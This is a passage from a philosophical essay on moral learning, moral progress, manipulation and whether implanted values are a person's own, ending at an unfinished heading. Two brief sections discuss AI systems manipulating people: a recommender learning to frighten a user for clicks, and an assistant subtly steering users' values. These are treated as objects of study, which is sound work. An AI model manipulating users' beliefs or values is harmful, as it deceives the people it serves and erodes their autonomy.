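The links record what a majority thought about moves that fictional people made. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each move look like a gain, so some of the agreement may be a response to good storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Taylor's third step suggests testing this by showing other participants an equally well-written story about the reverse move. It would not be hard to write one about a person whose enthusiasms all faded until they learned to practise every day. If people approved of both moves, the link would be little evidence that the original move was a gain.

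A majority can share a mistake even with better stories. If Freedman's simulated sixteenth-century jurors had built a moral graph, many of its links would probably have pointed towards obedience and away from equality.

Still, Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants with different politics agreed on many links even on abortion, which makes it less likely that the links merely reflect one side's ideology. They also found that the graph could favour the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the interviews, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in these interviews was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in a ranking that used chains of links, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging if people who have faced the decision understand it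 better, but it is only one value on one question.

Whether agreement proves much also depends on what there is to learn. A realist should treat it as testimony, which is stronger when the witnesses are well informed and reach their judgments independently. Three stories by the same author provide little independence. Some constructivists would say that agreement after a fair enough discussion is part of what makes a value better, but 15 minutes with a chatbot is probably not a fair enough discussion. An expressivist would take each link as a sign that most participants approved of the move, but could still disapprove of it.

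Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the moral graph part of a larger proposal for AI systems and the institutions around them. They object that a list of preferences looks the same whether a person reconsidered what matters or gave in to pressure, and that free text admits almost anything as a value, including slogans. They propose *thick models of value*, which specify what can count as a value and how values support one another. One way to build such a model is to accept a new value only if it demonstrably improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. A person torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the people they talk to, which explains when each should come first.

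This would turn something like Taylor's argument into a rule for updating an AI system's record of a person's values. Edelman and colleagues also imagine AI assistants that help people develop their values. If a user wanted to live healthily, such an assistant might ask whether they cared about energy and enjoyment or about better test results. The proposal is mostly theoretical, and Edelman and colleagues leave open how to tell whether such an assistant is giving real moral help or subtly manipulating the user. Requiring a new value to improve on the old one does not answer this question, because somebody still has to judge what the old value was missing, and a manipulative assistant would readily suggest an answer.

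### What would make Ana's change a case of learning

The original story says only that Ana weighed evidence and talked with people who live differently from her. For her change to be moral learning, more would have to be true:

1. Something she came across was a good reason to give safety more weight. Her neighbours really were afraid, for example, and being kept indoors by fear really is bad in some of the same ways as a curfew.
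2. She changed because of that reason. If she liked her new acquaintances and would have adopted whatever weights they had, the reason did no work.
3. The error was really hers. She had in fact overlooked her neighbours' fear, and did not just accept a story in which she had.
4. Going back would not have been an equally good correction. If her new friends also made her forget what it is like to live under a curfew, she replaced one omission with another.
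5. The reason was strong enough for the size of the shift. Her neighbours' fear might justify raising the weight on safety from 0.3 to 0.4 without justifying 0.7.

Realists, constructivists and expressivists could all accept this list, though they would explain differently what makes the reason in the first condition good. The list doesn't include Ana's approval of her change, because Ben may approve of his just as warmly. Nor does she need to be able to explain what she learned, since some people learn from experience long before they can put the lesson into words, and Ben might explain his change more fluently than she can.

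## When a society's change counts as moral progress

### Judging the past by the present

People who judge the past by today's values will tend to see history moving towards the present, even if values have drifted at random. Many people judge it this way when they cite past slavery, torture and subjection of women as evidence that their society has better values than it had three centuries ago.

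Suppose a society has three values, freedom, equality and piety, which all start at 0. Every century, a coin toss for each value moves it up or down by 1. Six centuries might go as follows:

| Century | Freedom | Equality | Piety | Squared distance from century 6 | Squared distance from century 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
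| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 12 |

Each distance is the sum of the squared differences on the three values. In century 2, for example, freedom is already at its final level, while equality and piety are each 2 away from theirs, so the distance is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. Historians in century 6 would notice setbacks in centuries 1 and 4 but would mostly see their ancestors growing wiser, while a visitor from century 0 would mostly see decline.

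Over many runs, the average squared distance from the final values would start at 18 and fall by 3 every century, but a single run can look quite different. If all three values rose for three centuries and then fell back to 0, the historians would admire their earliest ancestors and condemn the centuries in between.

Human values may not drift at random. But if we would usually expect to see apparent progress whether or not moral progress had happened, seeing it is weak evidence that it did.

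In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlined a way to test whether values drift or tend towards the correct ones. He imagines 26 values, each running from −1 to +1. If history tends towards the correct values, cultures close to them should stay close, and distant cultures should slowly approach. If values drift, no position should be hard to leave, and trends in different cultures should run in both directions. A reader replied that a random walk with momentum, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely, would also look like a steady trend. Schwitzgebel had allowed for some inertia, so he thinks comparing cultures is a better test than following one over time.

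Even a trend that passed this test might not be a moral one. Schwitzgebel credits another philosopher with suggesting that capitalism could be pushing every culture in the same direction. So anyone who finds a trend still needs an argument that it is an improvement.

### Convergence on liberal values

The philosopher Michael Huemer has such an argument. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He collects evidence that the world has moved towards it. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Every country has outlawed slavery. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral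 progress*, sets out Huemer's reasoning in steps, which in short are:

1. Across cultures, people have been converging on liberal values on many separate issues.
2. If there are objective moral truths that people can discover, we should expect convergence.
3. If there are not, we should expect divergence.
4. The best explanation of the convergence is therefore that people have come to recognise the truth of liberalism.

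Huemer denies that the trend could be a random walk, because the changes fit together, have run the same way for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He also explains how a society full of biased people could improve. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries. They see some of their society's errors, tend to argue better than their opponents and often hold influential positions. If they succeed, the next reformers start from a less biased society. John Locke, for instance, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheism. Once toleration of other religions was normal, extending it to atheists was a much smaller step.

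Critics can accept the trend and explain it by selection, wealth or power instead. Huemer makes a good case that genetic selection is far too slow to explain it. Legal racial segregation ended in the United States in the 1960s, and nobody attributes that to genetic selection against racists. Selection among groups could work faster. Another of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested that large cooperating groups outcompete small ones, so norms that extend cooperation to more people would spread whether or not they were true.

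Huemer argues against wealth as an explanation for changing values, pointing out that aristocrats were rich and secure, and they were the ones oppressing everybody else. But whole countries may behave differently from a rich minority in a poor country. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, describes Christian Welzel's analysis of 49 nations. Welzel studies what he calls emancipative values, which stress free choice and equality. Growth in national wealth and a rise in these values each predicted the other.

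Cofnas's explanation relies mainly on power. Most people dislike being abused, so they push for liberal treatment whenever they have enough influence to get it. On his account, early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and kept a rough equality among men. Farming brought hierarchy back, and the majority has been pushing against it ever since, with slow and uneven success. As societies become less violent, people also empathise with one another more easily, which makes them even more liberal.

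Huemer mainly objects that rival explanations need a separate cause for each issue, and a coincidence to explain why the causes all pushed in the same direction. Cofnas's explanation largely avoids this problem, because slavery, torture, dictatorship and conquest all hurt large numbers of people who would resist if they could. If he is right, the third premise is false. Self-interest doesn't explain why people who gained nothing from abolition supported it, so for them Cofnas has to rely on empathy. He argues that natural selection gave us empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Huemer could answer that empathy might still help people notice moral truths. Cofnas holds that convergence by itself favours neither side, but he also gives reasons to think his explanation may fit the facts better than Huemer's.

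The first premise also needs care. *Worldwide divergence of values* found that differences between countries had grown on 27 of 40 questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. Yet *Cultures and Persons* reports that emancipative values rose in almost every nation sampled, and fastest in knowledge economies. Both can be true. If one country moves from 0.3 to 0.4 on a liberal value while another moves from 0.5 to 0.8, both have become more liberal and the gap between them has doubled. On this evidence, countries have recently moved in the same direction without growing more alike, though the surveys cover decades and Huemer's claim is about centuries.

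They may not have found that direction independently, either. In an interview summarised by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that a lasting movement against slavery arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It won over Britain and its empire, then the rest of the world. If so, worldwide abolition was more like one discovery that spread than many separate ones. Huemer can reply that modern astronomy also spread around the world, and did so because it was right. But astronomers in a new country could check the predictions themselves, while an empire can impose a law on people it has not persuaded.

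Huemer's argument is therefore better at showing that moral change isn't a random walk than at showing that liberalism is true. People living through the change could hardly have used the argument. Someone looking for convergence in 1700 would have found slavery in many societies and no lasting movement against it, and might well have concluded that slavery was permissible. Huemer thinks reformers of the time could still have relied on their moral intuitions, but slaveholders also had moral intuitions.

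### Solving problems without a final goal

In *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher describes progress as getting away from problems rather than as approaching a final goal. Medicine can likewise improve by curing diseases although nobody can describe perfect health. On this view, we judge a change by whether it solved or reduced a problem that people already had. How close it brought them to our values is irrelevant, so the coin-toss example does not directly threaten this view.

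It does matter who decides what counts as a problem. Slavery solved a problem for planters, who wanted cheap labour. Kitcher's answer is to imagine a conversation that meets three conditions:

- **Inclusion.** Everyone the practice affects takes part, or has someone to represent them.
- **Information.** The participants do not rely on false beliefs about the facts.
- **Mutual engagement.** Each participant tries to understand what the others want, and looks for an outcome that everyone can live with.

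A change is progress if the people in such a conversation would conclude that it dealt with a real problem. A meeting of planters about their labour supply fails the first condition, inclusion, and probably the other two. If enslaved people were present, the planters' solution, slavery, would look like a far worse problem than the one it solved. People brought up to accept a narrow role may not complain about it, so inclusion requires more than counting complaints. Others may have to raise the problem for them.

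A sceptic will object that these conditions already contain much of what modern egalitarians believe. An eighteenth-century aristocrat would have denied that a servant's wishes mattered as much as his own, so the rules of the conversation seem to bring present-day values back in. Kitcher has a partial defence, because even the aristocrat should accept that it is hard to find out whether a problem has gone away without asking the people who had it. But this only supports listening to them. To require an outcome that everyone can live with, Kitcher also needs the claim that everyone's interests count, which an aristocrat could consistently reject.

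People could have applied part of this standard at the time. In 1790, anyone could have noticed that the people most affected by the slave trade had no vote in Parliament. But nobody could have arranged Kitcher's conversation, so people could only guess at its conclusion, and those in the best position to guess often had something to lose.

### Security and inclusion

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell study one kind of moral progress, the growth of what they call *inclusivist* morality, which gives moral weight to people outside one's own group. According to Cofnas, they pointed out in 2016 that strangers could bring our distant ancestors disease, violence, competition for food or beliefs that threatened the group's unity, but also trade and mates. They suggested that human moral psychology evolved to respond to how dangerous conditions were. When people detect signs of threat, they tend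 to develop an exclusive morality that favours their own group. In safer and more prosperous conditions, a more inclusive morality can develop.

The same mechanism can also make people less inclusive. War, an epidemic or a collapse in living standards could have this effect even if people had heard no new argument against outsiders, and so could a mistaken belief in a threat. If the crime stories that Ben read had all been about immigrants, they might have narrowed his moral concern even if no immigrant had harmed him. A politician could try to turn people against a minority in the same way. On this account, a society cannot count on keeping its inclusive values just because it has held them for a few generations.

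Cofnas accepts that inclusive morality won't flourish among people who see each other as dangerous, but he thinks the theory leaves a lot out. He argues that men oppressed women because women had less power, not because men took them for a disease-carrying enemy, and that women gained better treatment partly by fighting for it. Cofnas concedes, however, that concern has also grown for animals, which can't campaign for themselves. Security probably makes inclusion easier, while other causes determine who benefits and when. Huemer's aristocrats, who were secure and still oppressive, fit this weaker claim.

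The mechanism does not itself make inclusion good, since it would work the same way if the correct morality favoured one's own tribe. Buchanan and Powell's theory still gives people something to check while a change is under way. If they exclude a group because they believe it carries disease or plans violence, they can investigate whether it does. If the belief is false, they lose that reason for excluding the group, although their hostility may remain. This check works best when the exclusion is based on fear, and is much less useful when people exclude others because they benefit from it.

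### Correcting the biases of the powerful

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher in the pragmatist tradition of John Dewey, judges a change by the method that produced it. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she compares moral inquiry with medical trials. Researchers know that wishful thinking distorts their judgment, so they run trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who received the real drug. The results could still be wrong, but they deserve more confidence than results from trials without such precautions. Anderson thinks power distorts moral judgment in a similar way. People who benefit from a rule, and can force others to obey it, easily come to believe it is fair. A change of values deserves more confidence if it came about through practices that counteract this bias.

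Her main case is the abolition of slavery, especially by Britain. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of her lectures, recounts her opening example, John Newton. He captained slave ships, and raped, tortured and killed captives. Though deeply religious throughout, he felt no moral scruples about this. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. His case suggests that sincerity and private reflection were not enough to make him see that it was wrong.

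Anderson finds the same bias in people who opposed slavery. The French philosopher Condorcet thought slavery violated the rights of enslaved people, but he proposed to free them so gradually that many would have remained slaves for decades. He also thought the law violated women's rights, but he demanded equality for women at once. Because Condorcet accepted that both groups had rights, Anderson attributes the difference to bias. The comparison is suggestive, but Condorcet also feared that immediate emancipation would ruin the economy, and he may have seen no such danger in letting women vote.

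In her view, the bias was corrected by *contention*, meaning the ways people complain about a rule, demand that it change and disrupt life under it. In Britain, abolitionists organised petitions, criticised lawmakers and boycotted sugar. Formerly enslaved people published accounts of their experiences. Resistance by the enslaved also provided evidence. American slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but enslaved people kept escaping north, and there was no similar movement of free workers going south to become slaves.

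This evidence varies in strength. The escapes are very hard to explain away, because people risked their lives to leave conditions they knew well. Anderson also gives weight to the hundreds of thousands of people who organised against slavery, since she thinks moral rules should be acceptable to everybody. But a movement's size alone proves little, because large crowds have also demanded the expulsion of minorities, and the Bath summary notes that social movements can be reactionary. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask whether a movement lets people challenge rules that others have forced on them or helps the powerful ignore those people.

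*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States replaced slavery with wage labour. Freed people disputed the terms they were offered, and Anderson argues that this won them more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and partly corrected racist ideas about them. This supports her claim that participation by the people affected improves on reflection by well-meaning outsiders.

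It is harder to show that contention changed British minds. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the start of the campaign in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Manufacturing was also growing, and people who lived by it generally had less to lose from abolition than planters did. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that the available evidence does not show that moral reasoning causes moral progress, in general or in particular historical cases. Anyone who credits contention instead faces the same difficulty of separating one cause from everything else that was happening, even if the paper may seem to support Anderson's doubt that argument alone achieves much.

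Her standard also depends on some moral assumptions, above all that the people who live under a rule should have a say in whether it is acceptable. It depends less on today's verdict about slavery than Huemer's list of improvements does, because the idea that self-interest distorts judgment is old and widely shared. People could also have used her standard while the change was happening. In 1790, a Briton who was unsure about the slave trade could have asked who profited from it, whether its defenders had listened to any enslaved people, and what enslaved people did when they had the chance to leave. The answers would have given them good reason to distrust the defence of slavery decades before Parliament abolished it.

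### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a much darker account of recent change. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave in 2024. Combined with his other writing on the subject, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People within a culture share many norms, so harmful norms of this kind disappear mainly when cultures that hold them lose out to others.
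2. In the past few centuries, a huge variety of peasant cultures has given way to a few hundred national ones, and elites around the world now share much the same culture.
3. Famine and war destroy far fewer cultures than they used to.
4. Norms keep changing within cultures anyway, often because activists promote changes for reasons unrelated to survival.
5. Harmful changes therefore build up faster than selection removes them.

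Falling birth rates are one of his main examples. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people increasingly inherit values as abstract ideas, which they must infer from examples such as films, songs and famous events. Each generation may infer something slightly different, so copying becomes less accurate.

The coin tosses can show why the strength of selection matters. Suppose one fixed set of values would best help a society survive. Each century, competition removes a share *s* of the society's distance from that set on every value, and then the tosses move the values again. In the long run, the average squared distance settles at 3 / (1 − (1 − *s*)²). If competition removes half the distance each century, the average is 4. If it removes a tenth, the average is about 16. With no selection, the average grows by 3 every century.

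The most important reply is that selection favours survival, which is different from moral goodness. In Cofnas's account, competition among farming societies spread hierarchy and militarism, and the victors wiped out or absorbed egalitarian hunter-gatherers. If so, weaker selection may have allowed people to give up conquest and slavery. Hanson can answer that good values are of little use if the societies that hold them die out. That is a serious concern, but it makes survival a limit on acceptable change, not the measure of progress.

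Almost every country surveyed has moved towards emancipative values, which does not look like independent random drift. But a shared elite culture could carry many countries in the same mistaken direction. The World Values Survey also shows growing differences between countries, which is evidence against the idea that variety is disappearing, at least over recent decades. A great deal of variety could still have been lost before the surveys began.

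Hanson may also underestimate how well people can correct a culture from the inside. Britain gave up slavery without first collapsing, because campaigners changed a widely shared norm by showing what it did to people. Freed people later helped to revise the arrangements that replaced slavery. Hanson's worry has more force for harms that appear only after several generations, as the effects of low birth rates might, because people are slower to notice them.

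People can track birth rates and the loss of distinct cultures as they happen, so they could act on his general warning early. But they may have to wait generations to learn whether a particular norm endangers their society. In 1790, someone worried about drift could have warned against abolition too, since activists were promoting it for reasons that had little to do with survival. That warning would not have helped anyone decide whether to sign a petition against the slave trade.

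## Manipulation, and whether a person's history matters

Abolitionists set out to change what other people cared about, and so did whoever chose Ben's crime stories. To call only one of these manipulation, we need a definition of manipulation. Even a good definition wouldn't settle whether Ben's new weights are really his.

### Three kinds of definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups. Its main example is Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but couldn't convince her with reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, play on her fears, or threaten to end their friendship. People call all of these manipulation, so a definition should cover them.

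According to the first group, manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but none of Irving's tactics, since Tonya still thinks about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum more plausibly define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But a teenager who nags a parent for a phone is manipulating them without hiding the influence or the aim. Widening the definition to every non-rational influence would cover too much. A graphic picture of a car crash may stop a driver from texting without telling them anything new, and it is not obviously manipulative.

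The second group treats manipulation as *trickery*. Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. On this view, deception is one kind of manipulation. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards are the manipulator's own or objective. If the person who chose Ben's stories sincerely thought that cities were deadly, Ben's fear would meet that person's standards but might still be excessive. Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to both versions. If Tonya gives in to keep Irving's friendship, knowing that he really would end it otherwise, she may have no false belief or unsuitable emotion.

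The third group treats manipulation as *pressure* that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course, but takes it to avoid upsetting the doctor. Refusing would be awkward, but not overwhelmingly hard. Misdirection, however, can manipulate someone without pressure, as when Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Most philosophers in this group accept such cases, and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

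Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that both work by causing a mistake. Trickery causes a faulty mental state, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, as when a parent buys the phone to stop the nagging but still thinks it's a bad idea. But people sometimes give in to pressure for good reasons. If losing Irving would really be worse for Tonya than changing her plans, it is hard to say what mistake she made. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any such definition will work. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another in various ways, such as exploiting a weakness or operating a person like a machine, without all sharing one feature.

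### Manipulation that nobody intends

Perhaps no person chose Ben's stories. A recommender system, the software that picks what a website shows each user, might have learned that frightening stories kept him reading. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions that a definition for such systems might include:

| Dimension | Meaning | Can it apply if no person intends it? |
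|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Changing the person would earn the system a higher score in training | Yes, because it depends on how the system is trained |
| Intent | The system's behaviour comes from something like planning how to reach an objective | Yes, but only in this technical sense |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Yes, because it depends on what the person knows |
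| Harm | The person ends up worse off than they otherwise would have been | Yes, because it depends on the outcome |

A system has an incentive to change a person when it can raise its score by doing so. If frightened people click more, a system scored on clicks has an incentive to frighten Ben. A system scored over months has more opportunities, since it can change him gradually. But a badly trained system might never act on the incentive, and one that is trying things out might frighten him once by accident.

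Carroll and colleagues add intent as a criterion to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. One definition they discuss, by the computer scientist Henry Ashton, says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Researchers often cannot look inside a system to check what it foresees, but they could change the circumstances and see whether it adapts. If Ben lost interest in burglaries and the system switched to assaults, that would be some evidence of planning. However, no method of measuring intent is generally accepted.

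To judge whether the website harmed Ben by changing his values, we need a *baseline* to compare them with. His values at the start of the year are a poor baseline, because people also change for good reasons. The values he would have had after a year without the website are a better one, but someone has to decide what he would have read instead, and his values could have become worse during that year too.

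Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but does not agree. This would make nagging coercion, which seems too strong.

Philosophers who think manipulation needs a human-like intention can deny that software manipulates anyone, or say that it does so only loosely. Others weaken the requirement. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. For Michael Klenk, it is enough to try to influence people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what one wants. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, similarly suggests asking whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law. These proposals fit the website case well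 if its owners checked only that the stories got clicks. It is less clear how they apply to a company that took every reasonable precaution and still frightened Ben. He would have the same grounds to distrust his new weights, even if nobody deserved blame.

### Frankfurt's view

Whether Ben's new weights are his own is a separate question from whether someone manipulated him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's answer depends on a person's meta-preferences and doesn't mention the influence. For example, one smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't, while another is happy to be a smoker. Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if they are wholeheartedly behind it and it fits with the rest of their mind. The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Moral Responsibility* (2025), quotes him as adding that, for judging responsibility, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

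This is a *structural* view, because it depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now. On a *historical* view, where the attitudes came from can also matter. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, both for whether a value is a person's own and for whether the person is responsible for acting on it. Frankfurt thought ownership and responsibility went together, but the arguments about one do not always apply to the other.

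A structural view is attractive partly because we usually give a neighbour credit for his generosity without investigating where it came from. Everyone's values also began with influences they did not choose, so if a bad origin could disqualify a value, we might worry that few would be left.

### Ann and Beth

Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells Mele's best-known challenge to this view, a story about two philosophers. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing values. Beth then stays late to review a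 manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

The argument against structural views can be set out in six steps:

1. If a structural view is correct, whether a value is someone's own depends only on how their attitudes fit together now.
2. After the brainwashing, Beth's attitudes fit together in the same way as Ann's, in every respect that a structural view counts.
3. So if a structural view is correct and Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own, Beth's is her own too.
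4. Ann's devotion is her own.
5. Beth's is not.
6. So structural views are false.

Someone could try to reject the second step. A reviewer of Mele's *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that Frankfurt could say of a similar victim that she doesn't identify with her new desires, because she is not herself that day. But if her attitudes fail to count only because of their origin, Frankfurt would be conceding that history matters.

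Structuralists more often reject the fifth step and say that Beth's values are now hers. Manuel Vargas, whom Cyr quotes, imagines brainwashers who make Beth evil for one day. Vargas thinks she is responsible for what she does that day because she has the control that responsibility requires and acts with ill will. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* defends the similar position that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility.

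David Brink imagines a woman called Fig with the psychotic delusion that Professor Plum is a threat. Manipulators then make her able to respond to reasons, and she kills him. Brink holds her fully responsible. His case is less helpful for deciding about Beth, because Fig's manipulators gave her an ability she lacked, while Beth's manipulators took away values she had thought through.

The structural reply is easier to accept if we separate what the dean did from what Beth is like now. A structuralist can say that he did her a terrible wrong by destroying the life she had chosen. Perhaps people hesitate to call the new values hers because they are angry with the dean. Mele answers by supposing that a brain tumour caused the same change. He expects that most people who excuse Beth in the original story would still excuse her, though there is nobody to be angry with. If he is right, the fifth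 step does not depend on manipulation, because any sudden replacement of her values could support it.

Michael McKenna defended Frankfurt's kind of view in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), then developed a historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2016), while remaining officially agnostic about which is right.

### Mele's condition

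Mele does not claim that every implanted value excuses the person who acts on it. He argues that people do not act freely, and are not responsible for an action, if four things are all true:

1. For years, until the manipulators stepped in, the person's values ruled out their acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the action attractive.
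4. The change ensured one of two things. Either the person could not intentionally act otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther reportedly said he could do no other, or the only values that helped them to act otherwise also came from the manipulation and were radically unlike the erased ones.

The clearest case is an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind, receives a ruthless killer's values overnight, and acts on them the next morning. Beth is a less obvious fit. Cyr takes the condition to cover her, but someone who values many things above philosophy could surely still want to review a manuscript one evening. If so, she does not meet the first part of the condition. Beth could still lack responsibility, but the explanation would have to be something other than this condition.

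### Christman's conditions

John Christman's accounts are about autonomy, and so bear more directly on whether a value is one's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the first version, from 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire under these conditions:

1. They did not resist its development when they paid attention to the process, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
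2. The lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to something that inhibits self-reflection.
3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth fails the first condition. She was confident that long days in the office would destroy what was good about her life, so she would have resisted if she had known what the brainwashers were doing.

Christman revised the account in 2009, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, sets out the new version. It applies to the basic values and commitments that organise a person's life:

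1. The person is competent to form effective intentions based on the value.
2. They have a general capacity to reflect critically on it and on their other basic motives.
3. We imagine them reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, with an accurate account of how they came to have it.
4. After doing so, they would not be alienated from it. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the value cannot be part of an acceptable story of their life.
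5. Nothing would distort this reflection.

Christman intends these conditions to be jointly sufficient for autonomy. They are harder to apply to Beth, because the brainwashed Beth is now the one reflecting. She might be horrified to learn about the brainwashers. But she now puts philosophy first, so she might be as grateful as if they had cured an illness. She would then meet the fourth condition, and her autonomy would depend on whether the brainwashing had distorted her reflection. To decide that, we would need to know which of her present attitudes we can trust, which is very close to what we were trying to find out.

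Quante also objects that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation is too much. The test is too easy to pass if only deep alienation counts, but if any alienation counts, the test is as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid. If Beth mostly likes her new life but misses her weekends, she could pass or fail depending on how much alienation is allowed.

### Ordinary upbringing

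Parents also instil values without consent, in children who are too young to assess them. If lack of consent disqualified Beth's values, it would disqualify nearly everyone's. Cyr turns this into an argument against historical conditions:

1. People whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do. Otherwise no child could ever begin to be responsible.
2. There is no relevant difference between them and people like Beth.
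3. So people like Beth can be responsible, even though they fail the historical conditions.

Mele rejects the second step. He points out that children have some control over their values before they are responsible for anything, because they learn from the results of their actions. Suppose Mickey is a very nice little boy, and manipulators give him a little rascal's values overnight. In the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Blaming him seems unfair, although he was never responsible for being nice. Mele's four-part condition does not apply to Mickey, because it requires him to have been responsible for his long-standing values. Mele relies instead on the small part Mickey played in shaping his old values, how different the new ones are, and how unlikely the unkind act would otherwise have been.

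Cyr replies by comparing two boys who have the same abilities and values. Tony developed his in the ordinary way, and Anton has just received his from manipulators. If neither boy was responsible for how he acquired them, Cyr sees no reason to hold Tony responsible and excuse Anton. But Cyr expects defenders of historical views to have different intuitions about the case.

The upbringing objection shows that a historical account needs more than lack of consent to distinguish parents from brainwashers. One possible difference is that most parents leave their children able to change their minds. *Beyond History* argues that people hold a value autonomously only if they remain willing and able to review it in light of new evidence, and can give it up if they judge that best. Many upbringings pass this test, while a sect that punishes doubt might not. But the test may exclude some commitments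 we admire. A mother who could not stop loving her child, whatever the evidence, does not seem to lack autonomy. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Christman rejects this kind of requirement because it is unrealistic for commitments that completely define a person.

On Christman's 2009 account, a woman from a devout family can be autonomous without ever having questioned her faith, provided she would not be alienated from it if she reflected properly on how her parents taught it to her. This is a sensible verdict about many religious people, but upbringing also affects how people reflect. A girl who has learned that her wishes matter less than her brothers' may look back on her childhood and find nothing wrong. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, argues that oppressive upbringing undermines autonomy partly by damaging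 self-respect, which she considers necessary for autonomous choice. Her account explains the girl's case better, but because it requires self-respect, the girl's autonomy no longer depends only on where her values came from.

Cyr proposes a compromise in which a person's history can reduce responsibility but cannot remove it. The less control people had over becoming who they are, the less responsible they are for what they do as a result. Beth is therefore responsible for staying late, but less so than Ann would be. Cyr compares this with novels and films in which we learn about a villain's past and blame the villain less.

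The compromise can explain how responsibility changes after manipulation. In an extension of Mele's story, Beth has lived with her new values for a year and has come to embrace them as supporting what she always cared about most. Mele and Cyr agree that manipulated people can eventually become responsible for acting on implanted values. Cyr can attribute this to a gradual increase in control, while Mele has to specify when the manipulation no longer excuses them.

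The compromise also helps with weaker influences. Mele describes Carl, who has resolved to give up snacks and gives in to an urge about one day in ten. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl an urge of the usual strength, and he eats a snack. Mele thinks Carl is plausibly still responsible. We could imagine a long series of cases between Carl's and Beth's, each with slightly stronger manipulation, and it would be odd if full responsibility disappeared at a single point. However, the compromise also implies that a cruel man who becomes kind through a sudden religious conversion gets less credit for his good deeds than someone who slowly made himself kind. Cyr accepts this implication, but people who care mainly about what the man is like now will not accept it.

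### A person created in an instant

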